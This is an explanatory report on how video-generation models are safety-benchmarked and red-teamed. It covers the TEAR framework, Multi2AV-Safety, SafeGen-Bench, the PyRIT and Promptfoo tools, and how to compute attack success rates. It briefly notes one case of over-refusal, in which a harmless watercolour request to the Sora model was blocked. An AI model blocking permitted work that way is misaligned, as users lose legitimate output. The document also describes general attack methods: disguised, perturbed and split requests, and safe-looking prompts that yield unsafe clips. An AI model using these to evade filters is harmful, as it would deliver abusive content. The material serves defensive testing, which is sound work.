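An assessor can separate restraint from inability, as with languages, by also testing harmless requests of the same difficulty. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model renders 10% of harmless transformations correctly and 4% of harmful ones, while a second model renders 90% and 36%. The second model's safety failure rate is nine times as high. Yet both models render harmful requests 40% as often as harmless ones, so neither shows more restraint, and the first has a lower failure rate only because it is worse at transformations. The harmless rewrites in Multi2AV-Safety would suit this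 comparison.

Miao and colleagues infer from their results that safety risks will grow as video models improve. The temporal results support this, but they come from one capable model in one category. The prediction also assumes that safeguards don't improve. Researchers need to measure both ability and harm to see whether the two are generally correlated.

### Adding a starting image and a quality score

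*SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both, on models that take a prompt and a starting image together. It has 392 pairs of prompt and image in ten categories, or about forty per category. The researchers had GPT-4 describe scenes that could turn harmful, searched photo and video collections for matching pictures, and discarded unsuitable ones by hand. GPT-4 then wrote a prompt for each picture, and the researchers edited the prompts.

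The aim was to find composed harm, in which a harmless image and a harmless prompt together produce a harmful video. For example, a picture of two rival politicians and a request for two people to hug are each harmless, but the resulting clip shows an event that never took place. Not every pair fits this description, since some of the prompts were evidently suspicious by themselves. LLaMA-Guard, a guard model that reads only text, flagged 35% of the self-harm prompts but none of the misinformation prompts. Ma and colleagues report that guard models that check only the text or only the image had a failure rate of 80% across seven of the ten categories.

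GPT-4o gave each clip an unsafety score based on several of its frames. A second model scored quality, which here largely means how well the clip matched the prompt. The figures below are average scores, so CogVideoX's 44.5 does not mean that 44.5% of its clips were unsafe.

| Model | Access | Unsafety score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX | Open-weight | 44.5 | 66.8 |
| Open-Sora-Plan 1.2 | Open-weight | 33.6 | 63.2 |
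| I2VGen-XL | Open-weight | 31.0 | 50.1 |
| Kling 1.0 | Hosted | 24.7 | 59.8 |
| Runway Gen-3 Turbo | Hosted | 17.1 | 46.9 |

Gen-3 Turbo has the lowest unsafety score and also the lowest quality score. Given an ordinary request for a person dancing, it struggled to produce a coherent dance. Its low unsafety score is therefore probably due partly to its inability to generate what was requested, although Runway's filters also rejected some requests. CogVideoX has the highest unsafety and quality scores. Across the five models, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.78, but with so few models that could easily be chance.

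In Ma and colleagues' results, Kling scored almost ten points higher than I2VGen-XL for quality and six points lower for unsafety, so one model can produce higher-quality video than another and also be safer. This is an exception to the trade-off they describe between safety and quality. Kling had commercial filters and I2VGen-XL did not, which may well explain the difference. The trade-off seems usual, but not inevitable, when developers improve a generator without improving its safeguards.

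SafeGen-Bench has about forty pairs per category, so a ten-point gap between two models in one category may be noise. The study also did not report a human check of GPT-4o's scores, and relied on an earlier finding that GPT's assessments correlate with people's. That finding came from GPT-4 and text-only prompts, and the correlation was weak for illegal activities and misinformation, both of which SafeGen-Bench includes. All five models are also old. The study tested Kling 1.0, and customers now use 4.0.

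### Combined inputs and explicit requests

Jiang and colleagues compared Multi2AV-Safety with eleven earlier benchmarks, five of which cover still images. None of the eleven used sound or video as an input. Multi2AV-Safety contains 11,024 requests, including 1,450 in which every input is harmless on its own, 7,224 in which some inputs are harmful, and 2,350 in which all of them are.

Jiang and colleagues also sorted the requests by how they express the harm. Explicit requests state the harm openly, while disguised requests hide the intent. Perturbed requests contain small computed changes to the text or speech, and split requests divide a harmful event into fragments that each look harmless. The table shows how often each generator produced the requested harm.

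| Generator | Access | All requests | Explicit | Disguised | Perturbed | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | Open-weight | 91.65% | 96.22% | 83.47% | 88.00% | 88.00% |
| daVinci-MagiHuman | Open-weight | 78.76% | 88.49% | 64.27% | 78.67% | 70.77% |
| MiniMax H3 | Open-weight | 73.20% | 82.06% | 62.19% | 52.59% | 59.52% |
| Seedance 2.0 | Hosted | 34.02% | 31.18% | 34.75% | 44.72% | 42.07% |

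Explicit requests had the highest success rate on all three open-weight models and the lowest on Seedance, the only one with a commercial service's safeguards. A plausible explanation is that explicit requests are the easiest for a generator to follow and for a filter to detect. Without a filter, hiding the intent mainly makes the request harder to follow. The SafeGen-Bench results fit this explanation. Disguising the self-harm prompts reduced CogVideoX's unsafety score from 70.8 to 32.0 with one method and to 40.5 with another, and the text guard also caught fewer of the prompts.

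This affects the choice of test set, because a benchmark of only disguised prompts would understate how readily an open-weight model complies with explicit requests, while one of only explicit prompts would make a hosted service look safer than it is. The comparison is imperfect because the four groups of requests differ in their scenarios and mix of inputs, and the explicit group is by far the largest, with 6,475 requests.

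The overall rates also conceal large differences between input combinations. Seedance produced the requested harm in 65.87% of requests that combined text, sound and video, but in only 5.54% of those that combined an image, sound and video. Weighted by the number of requests, its rate was about 45% when the request included text and 17% when it did not. LTX-2's rate was lower with text (88.5%) than without it (96.5%). Seedance may refuse more requests without text, or it may follow them less accurately. The rates cannot show which, because a refusal and an irrelevant clip both count as failed attacks. Weak capability can therefore lower the rate for one kind of input, as it can for a whole model.

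The judges were chosen more carefully than in the earlier benchmarks. Three AI judges were unanimous on only 62.29% of the clips, while three human experts, who independently assessed all 32,592 clips, were unanimous on 96.26%. The human experts' agreement after allowing for chance, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.933 out of a maximum of 1. Such high agreement makes it unlikely that careless labelling produced the large differences between the generators, though it doesn't prove that the instructions the experts shared were right.

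### The Hong Kong comparison

In October 2026 the press reported a comparison by the University of Hong Kong's business school, which ranked video models separately for quality and safety. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 Pro came first for quality but sixth for safety, according to Inc. Russia. MiniMax's Hailuo-2.3 came first for safety and ninth for quality. Vzglyad's *Китайская нейросеть обошла американских конкурентов по качеству видео* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the comparison covered twelve models and that Seedance scored 3.84 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.47 for Google's Veo 3.1 and 3.27 for OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro.

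The safety test used requests involving misinformation, violence, discrimination, illegal acts and copyright infringement. Inc. Russia gives the safety ranks but not the scores, the number of requests or the judge, so the gap between first and sixth place could be small or large. The ranks also do not show whether Hailuo came first because it refused more harmful requests than its competitors or because it failed to render them, which is plausible given its ninth place for quality. MiniMax's newer H3, tested without a hosted service's filters, produced the requested harm in 73.20% of cases in Multi2AV-Safety. The two results are compatible because the models, the requests and possibly the safeguards were different, but Hailuo's rank may not reflect the safety of MiniMax's other models.

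A Chinese model's first place is also weak evidence about Chinese models in general. Vzglyad reports that Chinese models are behind American ones on safety. Zhenhui Jack Jiang, who led the study, made a similar point in an interview that Sina's *港大重磅视频AI测评出炉* (2026) relays, warning that Chinese developers would meet considerable resistance in Europe and America unless they improved. Chinese models could be behind overall even though one came first, if the others did badly enough. A model's own result is much more useful to someone choosing a model than the average for its country.

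HKU Business School (2025) had already tested 22 still-image generators and reported that some with excellent image quality were seriously deficient in safety. But 蔣, 李 and colleagues, in *Multimodal AI*, found that GPT-4o was the safest at generating new images and was also in the group just behind the leaders for quality.

### Whose rules, and which harms?

The three benchmarks with published categories overlap most on sex, violence, hate, crime and politics.

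| Harm | T2VSafetyBench | SafeGen-Bench | Multi2AV-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Two categories | Yes | Yes |
| Violence and gore | Two categories | Yes | Yes |
| Hate and discrimination | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Illegal activities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Political sensitivity | Yes | Combined with celebrities | Yes |
| Public figures | Yes | Combined with politics | No category |
| Misinformation | Yes | Yes | No category |
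| Copyright and trademarks | Yes | Yes | No category |
| Self-harm and animal cruelty | Part of violence | Two categories | No category |
| Personal information | No category | Yes | No category |
| Disturbing content | Yes | No category | No category |
| Temporal harm | Yes | No category | A type of request |

This overlap is weaker evidence of a consensus than it looks, because the benchmarks' categories share sources. T2VSafetyBench drew on the policies of three American companies. SafeGen-Bench drew on T2VSafetyBench, Pika's policy, the categories of two guard models, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies, and material from the World Health Organization. Multi2AV-Safety followed T2VSafetyBench and one other set of categories. Two of the three policies behind T2VSafetyBench, Anthropic's and Llama 2's, governed models that wrote text, so rules for chatbots still influence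 what researchers count as an unsafe video.

The effect is greatest where people reasonably disagree. T2VSafetyBench's definition of political sensitivity includes derogatory depictions of political figures and sensitive historical events. So a service that deliberately allows political satire would score worse than one that bans it, and a clip about a massacre might be illegal in one country and part of the school curriculum in another. The benchmark's "disturbing content" category includes horror, which is a legitimate film genre. SafeGen-Bench gives a person holding a phone with a visible Apple logo as an example of trademark infringement, though plenty of lawful footage shows the same thing.

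Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers' cultural background may have biased the results, and that benchmarks like theirs could encourage excessive censorship. An assessor can limit the problem by checking each category against the service's rules and the law where it operates, and reporting separately any category that neither prohibits. The average over all twelve categories then matters little.

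All three benchmarks omit some serious harms. None has a category for child sexual abuse material, although Sora 2 had dedicated classifiers for it. The omission is understandable because researchers in many countries cannot lawfully generate such clips, but it means that a good overall score does not show how a system handles the category many developers treat as the most serious. The benchmarks also do not record whether a private person consented to appear in a clip. Requests about public figures are a poor substitute, because a service can recognise a film star by name or face but not a former partner in an uploaded photograph.

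None of the three measures how often a complete service refuses legitimate requests either. Jiang and colleagues included 550 harmless requests, but used them only to test guard models.

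## How does an automated red-teaming framework test a model before release?

Unlike a benchmark, an automated red-teaming framework uses each model's results to choose further tests, so two models that start with the same cases are soon tested on different ones. The best time to run it is before release, when the developer can still retrain the model, change a filter or hold back a feature.

### The testing loop

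The developer first defines policy targets, which are the kinds of clip the system must not deliver. These need to be precise because the software has to determine thousands of times whether a test has succeeded. "Violent content" is too vague, but "one person beating another in a realistic scene, excluding boxing matches" is probably precise enough.

A language model usually writes the test inputs aimed at each target, often starting from seed cases that people wrote or took from a benchmark. The framework sends these inputs to the model being tested and saves the resulting clips.

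One judge then gives a verdict on the prompt and another on the clip. The prompt verdict helps explain a failure. If an openly violent prompt produces a violent clip, a better prompt filter would probably have stopped it. If a harmless-looking prompt produces the same clip, the filter had little to detect in the text, and someone might get such a clip without wanting it.

The framework records each case with its input, render seed, model version, clip and verdicts. In Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, a configuration file specifies the system under test, the categories of harm, the strategies for producing tests and the number of tests. A developer can also tag each run with the exact version of the code, which helps in reproducing a failure several updates later.

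The scores then go back to the component that proposes tests, which produces more cases like those that nearly succeeded and fewer like those that made no progress. If the scores reward only success, the software may keep finding variations on one weakness, so the developer should also reward variety or limit the attempts per target. The loop stops when the budget runs out or new failures become rare.

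### What automation adds, and what people still find

It is hard to tune a model to pass tests that change in response to it. The developer can also rerun the framework overnight after every update, which would be slow and expensive with human testers. Automation spares people some of the unpleasant work of writing and watching thousands of harmful cases, although someone still has to check the automated judges.

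The framework tests only for failures defined as policy targets, and it finds only those its judges can detect. It would probably miss a clip that humiliates a pupil through a joke known only at one school. It would also miss a fault in the permissions for registered faces, unless a developer had included a test for them. A person exploring the product might find either. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a non-profit organisation for software security, lists threats specific to generative AI that developers should test for in addition to conventional security testing. A framework that only sends prompts and judges clips covers part of that work.

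Direct evidence for this division of labour between human and automated testing is limited. OpenAI credits its internal red-teamers with identifying new challenges in Sora 2 that shaped its safeguards, but that doesn't show that automation would have missed them. In practice, the two methods inform each other. A human tester's discovery can become a new policy target, and the framework can then search for hundreds of related cases.

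### TEAR: searching for harm that develops over time

*TEAR* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2025), short for "temporal-aware automated red-teaming", describes a framework for finding temporal harm in text-to-video models. He and colleagues presented the work at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2026.

An automated red-teaming framework has an unusual threat model, in which the "attacker" is the developer auditing a model before release. The developer can query the model freely and use language and vision models as judges. An outsider with a paid account could run a similar test, but would see less of what happened inside the service.

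A test succeeds if the prompt looks safe and the clip is unsafe. In He and colleagues' notation, $p$ is the prompt, $M(p)$ the clip that model $M$ generates from it, $\Phi_P$ the prompt judge and $\Phi_V$ the video judge. Each judge returns 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, so the condition is

$$\Phi_P(p)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi_V(M(p))=1$$

The prompt judge consisted of three classifiers: a toxicity detector, a detector for sexual and other explicit text, and the guard model Llama Guard 3. A prompt counted as unsafe if any of them flagged it. GPT-4o judged the video clips.

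The researchers used 390 seed cases, with 65 each for violence, gore, self-harm, pornography, illegal activity and disturbing content. Many came from T2VSafetyBench. They tested two open-weight models, HunyuanVideo and Wan 2.2, and three commercial ones, Google's Veo 3.1, MiniMax's Hailuo 2.3 and Luma's Ray 2. The table shows how many seed cases led to an unsafe clip on the open-weight models.

| Category (65 cases each) | HunyuanVideo | Wan 2.2 |
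|---|---|---|
| Violence | 61 | 57 |
| Gore | 55 | 63 |
| Self-harm | 58 | 56 |
| Pornography | 29 | 27 |
| Illegal activity | 57 | 53 |
| Disturbing content | 61 | 58 |
| All 390 cases | 321 (82.3%) | 314 (80.5%) |

The best earlier method, FLIRT, succeeded in 57.2% of cases on HunyuanVideo and 56.4% on Wan 2.2. FLIRT was designed to test still-image generators, and He and colleagues adapted it to video themselves, so its lower score isn't surprising. The result does support the claim that still-image tests are a poor substitute for video tests. Ordinary video prompts led to an unsafe verdict in under 3% of cases, so the judge was not flagging everything.

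These success rates count only whether the clip was judged unsafe, while the formal condition also requires a safe-looking prompt. He and colleagues report separately how often prompts passed each of the three classifiers. For TEAR on HunyuanVideo, the pass rates were between 95.6% and 96.7%. If these rates describe the same prompts as the success rates, at least 71% of cases would meet the full condition, even if each classifier flagged different prompts and all of those prompts produced unsafe clips. The equivalent minimum for Wan 2.2 is 67%. FLIRT's prompts passed each classifier only about half the time, so it could meet the full condition in at most 51% of cases on HunyuanVideo. ART, another adapted still-image method, could reach at most 53% there. TEAR therefore stays well ahead under the full condition.

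Pornography had the lowest count for every method on both models, except for the ordinary prompts, which rarely succeeded in any category. This suggests that the cause is the models or the judge, not TEAR. For example, the models may have seen little pornography in training.

On the commercial services, attacks generally succeeded at least 85% of the time in most categories, and less than 80% of the time for pornography. About 98% of the prompts passed the services' input checks. Outside pornography, the success rates were close to those for the open-weight models, so the commercial safeguards seem to have stopped few attacks in those categories. Ray 2 had a slightly lower rate, which the researchers tentatively attribute to its following prompts less closely. If they are right, this is another case where a model appears safer because it is less capable. Other papers, such as *RunawayEvil*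 (2026), report similar failures in image-to-video models.

TEAR also worked without seed cases, with success rates falling only slightly, to 79.2% on HunyuanVideo and 76.9% on Wan 2.2, so a developer without a collection of harmful prompts can still use such a framework. TEAR covers only text prompts in six categories, so the developer would need other tests for likeness, uploaded images and sound, and over-refusal. All the success rates also depend on GPT-4o's verdicts, and they would be too high if GPT-4o often mistook harmless clips for harmful ones.

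### What each clip costs

He and colleagues did not try to find every failure, citing the high cost of generating video and the enormous number of possible prompts.

According to Promptfoo's *Google AI / Gemini*, Veo 3.1 currently costs $0.40 per second at ordinary resolutions, or $3.20 for an eight-second clip. A 500-token answer (a few paragraphs) from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash language model costs about a fifth of a cent. One attempt against the video model costs roughly 1,700 times as much as one against the language model, excluding the cost of judging the outputs.

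Feedback raises the attack success rate but multiplies the number of clips that must be generated. In TEAR, the success rate was 57% to 71% without feedback, depending on the model, and 83% to 95% after eight rounds, with the largest gains in the first three rounds. The table estimates the cost of similar searches with eight-second clips, assuming every case uses all its attempts.

| Test plan for 390 cases | Clips | Veo 3.1 | Veo 3.1 Lite |
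|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per case | 390 | $1,248 | $156 |
| First attempt and eight rounds of feedback | 3,510 | $11,232 | $1,404 |
| The same, with ten render seeds per attempt | 35,100 | $112,320 | $14,040 |

The real bill would be lower, because the framework can stop working on a case once it succeeds, and Google charges only for clips it generates successfully. But the table leaves out the judges' fees and any clips the developer generates while training the component that proposes tests. A large company could easily pay even the highest of these sums, but a university group or a small company might not.

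Time is also a constraint. In two example runs by Microsoft with OpenAI's Sora 2, generating and judging one short clip took a little over a minute. At that speed, processing 3,510 clips one after another would take almost three days. Running many requests at once shortens this, up to the service's limit.

A limited budget forces the developer to choose between depth and coverage. If a fraction $f$ of attempts in some area fail, independently of one another, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ attempts is

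$$1-(1-f)^n$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens in 1% of attempts, the developer needs 299 clips, which cost $957 at Veo's standard price. If a service accepts all eleven combinations of text, image, sound and video inputs, and the developer tests each combination in six categories, there are 66 areas to cover. Testing them all this way takes 19,734 clips and costs about $63,000 for one language. A guided search finds failures faster because it makes fewer attempts in areas where early attempts found no failures, but it may miss rare failures in those areas.

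The framework can cut costs by running the prompt judge first and generating clips only from prompts that pass. This misses no valid failures if, as in TEAR, only safe-looking prompts count. The developer can also reuse prompts that caused failures in other models. When He and colleagues took prompts that had succeeded on one of their five target models and ran them on another, between 68.5% and 82.6% succeeded, with an average of 76.4%. A stored collection of such prompts is therefore a good first test for a new model, though it can't find weaknesses that only the new model has. Another option is to search for failures on a cheaper version, such as Veo 3.1 Lite, and repeat them on the full one. But the two versions may fail in different ways, so some of the budget should go to searching directly on the version that users will get.

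### General-purpose tools

TEAR is a research framework, and many developers would rather start with an established tool. However, the best-known tools were first built to test language models, and their support for video generators is uneven.

PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming toolkit, can send prompts to a video generator and score the resulting clips. Microsoft's *OpenAI Video Target* demonstrates this with a harmless example, a raccoon dressed as a pirate eating a pastry. The software samples several frames, and a language model with vision checks whether each one shows the raccoon and the pastry. A second judge can evaluate a transcript of the soundtrack. In one example, the frames matched the description but the raccoon never expressed enjoyment of its croissant, so the test counted as a failure.

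This design is clear and easy to check, but the picture judge does not account for frame order, so an assessor looking for temporal harm would need to replace that judge. The transcript also leaves out music and screams, and the audio test counts as failed if the software cannot transcribe the sound.

The demonstration ends with a request to redo the raccoon clip in watercolour, which OpenAI's moderation system blocked. The request looks harmless, so this may be a small example of over-refusal. A tool that counts every block as a safety success would not detect such cases.

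PyRIT's video connector supports Sora 2 and Sora 2 Pro, according to Microsoft's *pyrit.prompt_target.OpenAIVideoTarget*. In September 2026, OpenAI shut down both models and the interface the connector relies on, with no direct replacement, according to OpenAI's *Video generation with Sora*. As of June, Microsoft offered Sora 2 as a preview on its cloud service, Azure, according to Microsoft's *Video generation with Sora 2 (preview)*, so an assessor with access there could perhaps keep using the connector. Anyone testing Veo, Kling or an open-weight model has to write a new connector.

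Promptfoo supports a wider range of current generators. According to its *Release Notes*, it added connectors for Sora and Veo in December 2025, and for Amazon's Nova Reel and Luma's Ray 2 a month later. By October 2026 it also supported Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash. However, its red-teaming features for media are designed for models that receive media as input. Promptfoo's *Multi-Modal Red Teaming* covers image and sound inputs, and the "video" strategy in its *Video Jailbreaking* guide covers video inputs. Neither guide explains how to judge a clip that the target has generated. An assessor can use Promptfoo to send requests to Veo and collect the results, but will probably need to supply a judge for the videos.

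garak, a vulnerability scanner for language models, is unsuitable for the main task. As garak's *Using generators* explains, it works with systems that take text and return text. One of its test components accepts an image as well, but garak still expects text back. It could nevertheless be useful for testing a service's prompt rewriter, which is often a language model.

### From a recorded failure to a release decision

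A framework outputs a list of failed cases, some of which share a vulnerability. TEAR's test of HunyuanVideo produced 321 such cases, and before fixing anything, the developer has to find out how many different problems they represent. Sorting them by wording doesn't help much, because prompts with very different wording can still exploit the same weakness. TEAR's prompts were varied even within each category, scoring between 0.69 and 0.76 on two measures where higher values mean less similar prompts. It is better to group cases by the type of harm and by what each layer of the system did, and then have a person look at a few clips from each group. If a single repair later fixes a whole group, its cases probably shared one vulnerability.

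Next, someone has to reproduce each failure. Rerunning the input with the same render seed and model version shows whether the record is accurate, and rerunning it with new seeds shows how often the failure happens. The framework kept the case because the original attempt failed, so that attempt should not count towards the failure rate. If a prompt causes a failure once in the search and twice in twenty new attempts, its estimated failure rate is 10%.

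The developer then decides which layer to repair. If the tool has stored each layer's decision, this is often straightforward.

| What the record shows | Where to look first | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The user's prompt openly asked for the harm and passed the filter | Prompt filter | Train it on similar requests |
| The user's prompt was harmless, but the rewritten one was not | Prompt rewriter | Change its instructions and filter its output |
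| Both texts looked harmless, but the clip was unsafe | Model and output checker | Train the model further, or use a checker that follows the sequence |
| The checker flagged the clip, but the user received it | Service software | Correct the fault that let the clip through |
| The judge called the clip unsafe, but human reviewers disagree | Judge | Correct its rules and judge the stored clips again |

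Failures that meet TEAR's condition mostly belong in the third row. A prompt filter could stop them only by blocking text that looks harmless, which legitimate users would soon notice. Failures in the last row require no change to the product. Promptfoo's software lets developers apply new grading rules to old results without rerunning the tests, which is especially valuable for video because they don't have to pay for the clips twice.

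The quickest repair is to block the exact prompts on the list. Those cases will then pass, but someone who words the request differently will probably still get the clip. To test whether a repair works more generally, the developer should set aside whole groups of similar failures before the engineers start, so that the engineers don't work on near-copies of the test cases. In an invented example, if a 60% failure rate falls to 3% on the cases the engineers saw but only to 45% on those set aside, most of the improvement is specific to the known cases. The developer should also run the framework again from the start, because it may find a way around the repair, and repeat the over-refusal test.

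A release decision is easier to defend if the developer sets the limits before seeing the results. For the most serious harms, a single reproducible failure might be enough to delay the release. For less serious ones, the developer might accept a low failure rate. Promptfoo's reports give a risk score from 0 to 10 that combines severity, probability and impact, and developers can set their release software to stop automatically if the score is too high. Separate limits for each category are safer than one limit on the overall score. If a system exceeds a limit, the developer may be able to restrict it instead of delaying the release. For example, if all the serious failures involve uploaded photographs, the developer can release the system without uploads.

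These options are more limited for an open-weight model. Only repairs to the model itself are sure to remain after release, and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. The decision should therefore rest on a final test of the model alone, even if the company's hosted version passes.

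## How far can an attack success rate be trusted?

One set of clips can produce several very different attack success rates. In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) submitted 123 unaltered requests for temporal harm from T2VSafetyBench to the open-weight model LTX-Video, using four render seeds for each. They added their own reconstruction of a typical prompt filter and output checker. An attempt succeeded if the clip passed both checks and a judge model labeled it harmful.

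| Requests counted | Per attempt | Per target |
|---|---|---|
| All 123 | 26 of 492 (5.3%) | 17 of 123 (13.8%) |
| The 52 that describe a harmful action made up of harmless-looking stages | 26 of 208 (12.5%) | 17 of 52 (32.7%) |

All four figures are correct, and the highest is six times the lowest.

### Attempts and targets

An attempt is one generated clip. A target is what the tester is trying to obtain, which may take many attempts. Suppose a tester makes $k$ attempts on each of $m$ targets, and let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if attempt $j$ on target $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Then

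$$\text{per-attempt rate}=\frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_{ij}\qquad\qquad\text{per-target rate}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\,s_{ij}$$

The per-attempt rate indicates how often a single request goes wrong. The per-target rate counts a target as a success if at least one of its $k$ attempts succeeds, so it indicates what a patient attacker can get. Extra attempts make the per-attempt rate more precise without changing it on average, but they can raise the per-target rate and never lower it. A per-target rate therefore means little unless the report states $k$.

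The per-attempt success rate alone doesn't determine the per-target rate, because some targets are easier to attack than others. If every target had the same chance $p$ of success on each attempt, the per-target rate after $k$ attempts would be $1-(1-p)^k$. In an invented example, attacks on each of model A's 100 targets succeed 10% of the time, while attacks on model B always succeed for ten targets and never for the other ninety. Both models have a per-attempt rate of 10%, but after twenty attempts per target, A's per-target rate is about 88% and B's is still 10%.

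Cao and colleagues' results show the same effect on a smaller scale. If every attempt had a 5.3% chance of success on every target, four attempts per target would succeed at least once on 19.6% of targets. The actual figure was 13.8%, because the successes were concentrated on some of the targets.

The ranking of two attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that one attack on a language model had a lower success rate than another with a single attempt, but a higher one with fifteen. They model the spread of success chances across targets with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. After $N$ attempts, for large $N$, the per-target rate is approximately

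$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the shape of the curve, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small $\alpha$ means that many targets have a near-zero chance of success, so the rate climbs slowly. With 100 attempts per target, this method predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts to within two percentage points on average, while a simpler method was off by twelve. Making 100 attempts is far cheaper than making 1,000, but still expensive for video. Generating 100 eight-second clips for each of 123 targets would cost about $39,000 at Veo 3.1's standard price. The fitted curve applies only to the requests, model and judge that produced it.

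Judging whether an attack works on a particular target takes more attempts per target than estimating an average success rate. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that testing language models with a single response per prompt misclassified 7.6% of prompts, and it recommends at least three responses. Three is probably too few for video. Cao and colleagues' search for more effective prompts used two render seeds, which gave different verdicts on 32% of targets. If an attack on a target succeeds 5% of the time, three attempts will all fail 86% of the time. Averages over many outputs vary much less. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of still-image models, a model trained on ordinary data had an unsafe rate over 10,000 images that barely changed with the generation seed.

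### Reporting a prompt on the seed that selected it

Cao and colleagues also tested whether an automated search could improve on the unaltered requests. For each target, a language model proposed rewordings, LTX-Video rendered them, and the software kept the one with the best score. In an early run on 60 targets, the researchers scored the chosen prompts on the same seed used in the search. The search appeared to succeed 46.7% of the time, compared with 11.7% for the unaltered requests. On four new seeds and 123 targets, the search succeeded in 7.5% of generations, compared with 5.3% for the unaltered requests.

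The search had tried 13 candidates per target and kept the best clip, which was often due to luck. If each of $K$ candidates independently has a chance $p$ of producing a successful clip, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p=7.5\%$, this is 37% for $K=6$, 64% for $K=13$ and 96% for $K=40$, even though no prompt is better than any other. The 46.7% in the early run is below the formula's 64%, as expected if some targets are much harder than others.

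Seed reuse doesn't explain the whole drop from 46.7% to 7.5%. The success rate for the unaltered requests also fell by more than half, even though they hadn't been selected for succeeding on a particular seed. The first 60 targets may have been easier, or the seed may have happened to suit them. The search had also changed to average each candidate's score over two seeds. The search's advantage over the unaltered requests is a better measure of the inflation, and it shrank from a factor of four to a factor of 1.4.

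To avoid the problem, a tester fixes two separate sets of seeds in advance, one for selection and one for reporting. The search uses only the first set. The tester then chooses one prompt per target, runs it on the second set and counts every attempt. Any method used for comparison runs on the same seeds. If a hosted service doesn't let users set the seed, the tester can make new attempts with the chosen prompt after the search and exclude the winning clip from the results. The later search needed 26 clips per target, and reporting added only four, or about 15%.

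The 46.7% is still informative as a per-target rate, the share of targets for which a 13-candidate search finds a harmful clip. That rate matters to someone who wants one clip and doesn't care whether the prompt would work again. A fair comparison would give the unaltered request 13 attempts too, rather than one. At 5.3% per attempt, those attempts could succeed on up to 51% of targets, so repeating the request might do as well as the search.

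Cao and colleagues point out that any search with feedback has this weakness if it uses the same clips for selection and reporting. The TEAR framework from He and colleagues also uses feedback, but some evidence suggests that its high success rates are not mainly due to luck. Most prompts that succeeded on one model also succeeded on another. A lucky seed would not carry over between models, although a judge's systematic mistakes could.

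### Unequal budgets

Two attacks can also use separate seeds correctly and still get very different numbers of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two attacks on a language model, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% attack was given 392 responses per request, of which only the one a scoring model rated most harmful was kept, while the other attack got a single response. If a request has a 1% chance of success per response, 392 responses will produce at least one success 98% of the time, so the comparison is weak evidence that the attack with the higher rate is better.

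Chouldechova and colleagues tried plain repetition on Llama 2, an older language model. They generated up to 50 responses to each of 160 unaltered requests and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is uncertain, but much of the apparent power of these attack methods can come from repetition alone.

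A video study should therefore also test unaltered requests, giving them as many attempts as the attack had, including the clips rendered during its search. Likewise, a developer comparing two versions of its own service should test both with the same search and budget. If the old version went through one round of testing and the new one eight, the new version may look worse even if it is safer. Feedback alone raised TEAR's success rates considerably on the same models.

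### What judge errors do to the rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe clips that it calls unsafe, and its specificity is the share of truly safe clips that it calls safe. If $p$ is the true rate of unsafe clips, the expected observed rate is

$$\text{observed rate}=p\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-p)\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

The second term consists of false alarms. Solving for $p$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

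$$p=\frac{\text{observed rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

If a hypothetical judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, an observed rate of 20% implies a true rate of $(0.20-0.05)/0.80=18.75\%$, so the error is small. But an observed rate of 7% implies a true rate of only $(0.07-0.05)/0.80=2.5\%$. Out of 1,000 clips, about 25 would be unsafe. The judge would flag about 21 of those and about 49 of the 975 safe clips, so most of the 70 flagged clips would be harmless.

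Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show which way the error goes. The observed rate is too high if the true rate is below

$$\frac{1-\text{specificity}}{(1-\text{specificity})+(1-\text{sensitivity})}$$

and too low if the true rate is above it. For the invented judge the dividing line is 25%. The same judge would therefore make a well-protected service look worse than it is and a badly protected one look better, which narrows the gap between them.

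The correction is only as good as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from clips that people have also labelled. In Lee and colleagues' method, the variance of the corrected rate $\hat{p}$ is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n}+(1-\hat{p})^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\hat{p}^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

Here $r$ is the observed rate in $n$ test clips, $q_0$ is the specificity measured on $m_0$ safe clips, and $q_1$ is the sensitivity measured on $m_1$ unsafe clips. Suppose the 7% came from 1,000 independent clips, and people labelled 200 safe and 200 unsafe clips. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate then runs from zero to somewhat over 6%, so the test can't distinguish a service that never fails from one that fails on one clip in twenty. Over three quarters of the estimate's variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity. At low failure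 rates, the developer should therefore spend most of the labelling budget on safe clips, preferably ones that resemble unsafe clips.

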